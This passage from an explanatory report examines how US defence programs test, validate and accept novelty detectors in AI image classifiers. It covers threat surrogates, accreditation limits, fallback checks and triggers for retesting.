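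This requirement is a good start, but robustness is a different goal from novelty detection. A robust classifier still recognizes a tank in heavy rain, whereas a novelty detector has to flag a vehicle that the classifier has no label for. The manual also sets no detection rate and no minimum number of unfamiliar samples or families, and it does not require testers to report each family separately. A program could probably meet the requirement as written with thousands of images of a few easy vehicles.

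The manual suggests two ways to judge whether a test is adequate: how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the real operating environment. A tester can calculate the first, but nobody can calculate the second for target novelties, because testers have no examples of the part of the environment that matters most.

Other requirements fit the one-page report well. Test plans must distinguish real from synthetic data and describe how the test data relate to the training data. A "data card" records the source of each dataset and the methods used to collect and label it. Testers must also evaluate whether users can interpret the system when it performs outside its expected range. The independent dataset should grow over time.

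Instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, and guidebooks add detail, as Jordan and Sparrow explained in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and a later department guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems.

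GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that as of March 2026 officials planned to revise the policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year. The department also has fewer people to apply them, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in the operational test office from 94 staff to 46 in May 2025, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* noted in October 2026 that the department's January 2026 AI strategy gives priority to speed. Testing dozens of hidden families takes time and staff, so the staff cut and the priority on speed could make thorough tests of novelty detectors less likely.

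### Validating threat surrogates

A threat surrogate is a target, simulator or computer model that represents an enemy system in a test. US program managers have to develop surrogates early and get them accredited, meaning an official body accepts them for a stated use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires the test plan to list the surrogates, their limitations and the resources needed to accredit them. The plan also has a section on test risks and limitations, where a list of untested target novelties would belong.

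DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, older guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, explains what validation involves. Each armed service compares the technical and operational attributes of the surrogate with those of the actual threat. For tests of space systems, the guidance ranks the options:

1. the actual enemy system;
2. an accredited surrogate;
3. an accredited simulation;
4. as a last resort, "white cards" or another artificial prompt.

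In 2024 the department cancelled the guidebook that contained this advice, but the ranking is still useful. The crew learns from a white card that something has happened, such as the arrival of a new launcher. This can test how the crew responds to a warning, but not whether the detector would have produced one.

Testers can validate a surrogate for a known missile by comparing its attributes with the missile's, but they cannot do this for a mock-up of an undisclosed launcher because they do not have the launcher's actual attributes. An accredited surrogate is therefore evidence about a threat that intelligence analysts already know fairly well, and a report should not imply that accreditation makes the surrogate a good stand-in for an unknown threat.

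The rules for simulations are stricter and more helpful on this point. Under *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), testers accredit a simulation only for a stated use and a stated range of conditions. They must set the acceptance criteria at the start, and may not validate the simulation with data used to build it. A lack of real measurements for part of the range "may prevent the accreditation" of the simulation there.

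A radar simulator that reproduces measured images of a T-72 and a BMP-2 could thus be accredited for those vehicles at the measured viewing angles, but the accreditation would not cover the hypothesised launcher. The manual lists partial remedies, including varying the simulation's inputs, comparing detailed models and asking experts. Physical laws can sometimes justify extending a result to conditions without measurements.

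It also separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. A wrong guess about the launcher's shape is systematic, so simulating 200,000 images instead of 200 would not reduce it. A validation report should state both kinds, even if the systematic uncertainty is only a rough estimate, and identify any unaccredited stand-in.

### Accept for a narrow use, add a fallback, or reject

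The decision depends mainly on what happens after a miss. Suppose the radar in the example records 10,000 images of known vehicles and 10 of the launcher on the truck chassis each day. On average, the detector raises 50 false alarms a day, flags 4 of the launcher's images and misses the other 6.

This can be acceptable if the detector's use is narrow. For example, the air force might use the flags only to decide which images analysts look at first, and keep every existing check on the rest. The six missed images would then get the same checks as before, but later. The acceptance document should name the radar, its mode, the region and the kinds of outlier on which the detector has passed its tests. In the example, it would also exclude jammed images, because their false-alarm rate of 4% exceeds the 1% limit.

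Narrow limits on a detector's use are harder to keep than to write. After months of useful flags, a crew may start to treat an unflagged image as a confirmed truck, a use the test does not support.

If the detector has a wider role, it needs a fallback that works even when the detector fails to raise a flag. The department's AI manual requires testers to support automated alerts and ways to return to safer modes when a fielded system performs badly. But if the novelty flag triggers the safer mode, the system won't switch to it for the six missed images.

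As a fallback, analysts could check a random 2% of unflagged images, about 199 a day. If the detector misses six launcher images a day, the analysts have an 11% chance of seeing at least one of them on the first day and a 70% chance within ten days. This is too slow to stop an attack but may reveal a blind spot early in a deployment, if the analysts recognize what they see. A second sensor can respond faster. The air force could also require someone to confirm every "truck" label by other means before anyone relies on it.

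Rejection is the right choice if a miss would do serious harm and no such fallback is available. But the classifier will still label the launcher a truck, and without the detector all ten images will pass unflagged instead of six. An official who rejects the detector should therefore decide at the same time whether to restrict or withdraw the classifier.

A poor detector may be worse than none if it makes crews trust unflagged labels too much. An exercise can test this by giving the detector to only some crews and counting how many wrong labels each group acts on.

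### When to test again

An acceptance decision applies to one version of the detector under the conditions of the test. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* provides for follow-on tests after system changes, declining performance, a new mission, a new operating environment or new threats. Program managers also have to set measurable triggers in advance. For a novelty detector, the list could look like this:

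| Event | What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor, radar mode or image processing | The known data | False-alarm rate, then every family |
| Retrained classifier, or conversion to new computer hardware | The features and scores | Threshold, false-alarm rate and every family |
| New class added to the known data | Similar outliers may now look familiar | As for a retrained classifier, with extra families close to the new class |
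| New region, season or kind of jamming | Backgrounds and noise | False-alarm rate and stand-ins under the new conditions |
| New use for the flags | The cost of a miss | The fallback and the required rates |
| Leak of the test images | Developers can tune to them | New families from a new red team |
| Leak of the detector or its threshold | An adversary can search for blind spots | Automated search, then a new red-team test |
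| Newly observed adversary system | The tester has a real example of a target novelty | The fielded version, on that system |

Retraining belongs on the list even if the training data stay the same, because the Department of Defense's AI manual warns that repeated training runs can produce different models.

The trigger for retesting a detector when false alarms rise needs a numerical threshold. Suppose analysts label 1,000 randomly chosen known inputs each week and the accepted false-alarm rate is 0.5%, so they expect five false alarms. If they retest after a week with 13 or more, a detector whose rate has not changed will trigger a needless test about once in ten years. If the rate has tripled to 1.5%, each weekly check has about a three-in-four chance of triggering a retest. The check cannot reveal a fall in the detection rate, because the sample contains no outliers.

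A newly observed adversary system is the rarest event on the list and the most informative. Before developers add its images to the training data, the tester should run them through the fielded version with its threshold unchanged. The report should give the result next to the rates for the stand-ins that were supposed to represent such a system. Over several years, these comparisons would show how well scores on stand-ins had predicted scores on real systems. The record would probably make the detector look better than it is, because people may take longer to notice a system that it missed.
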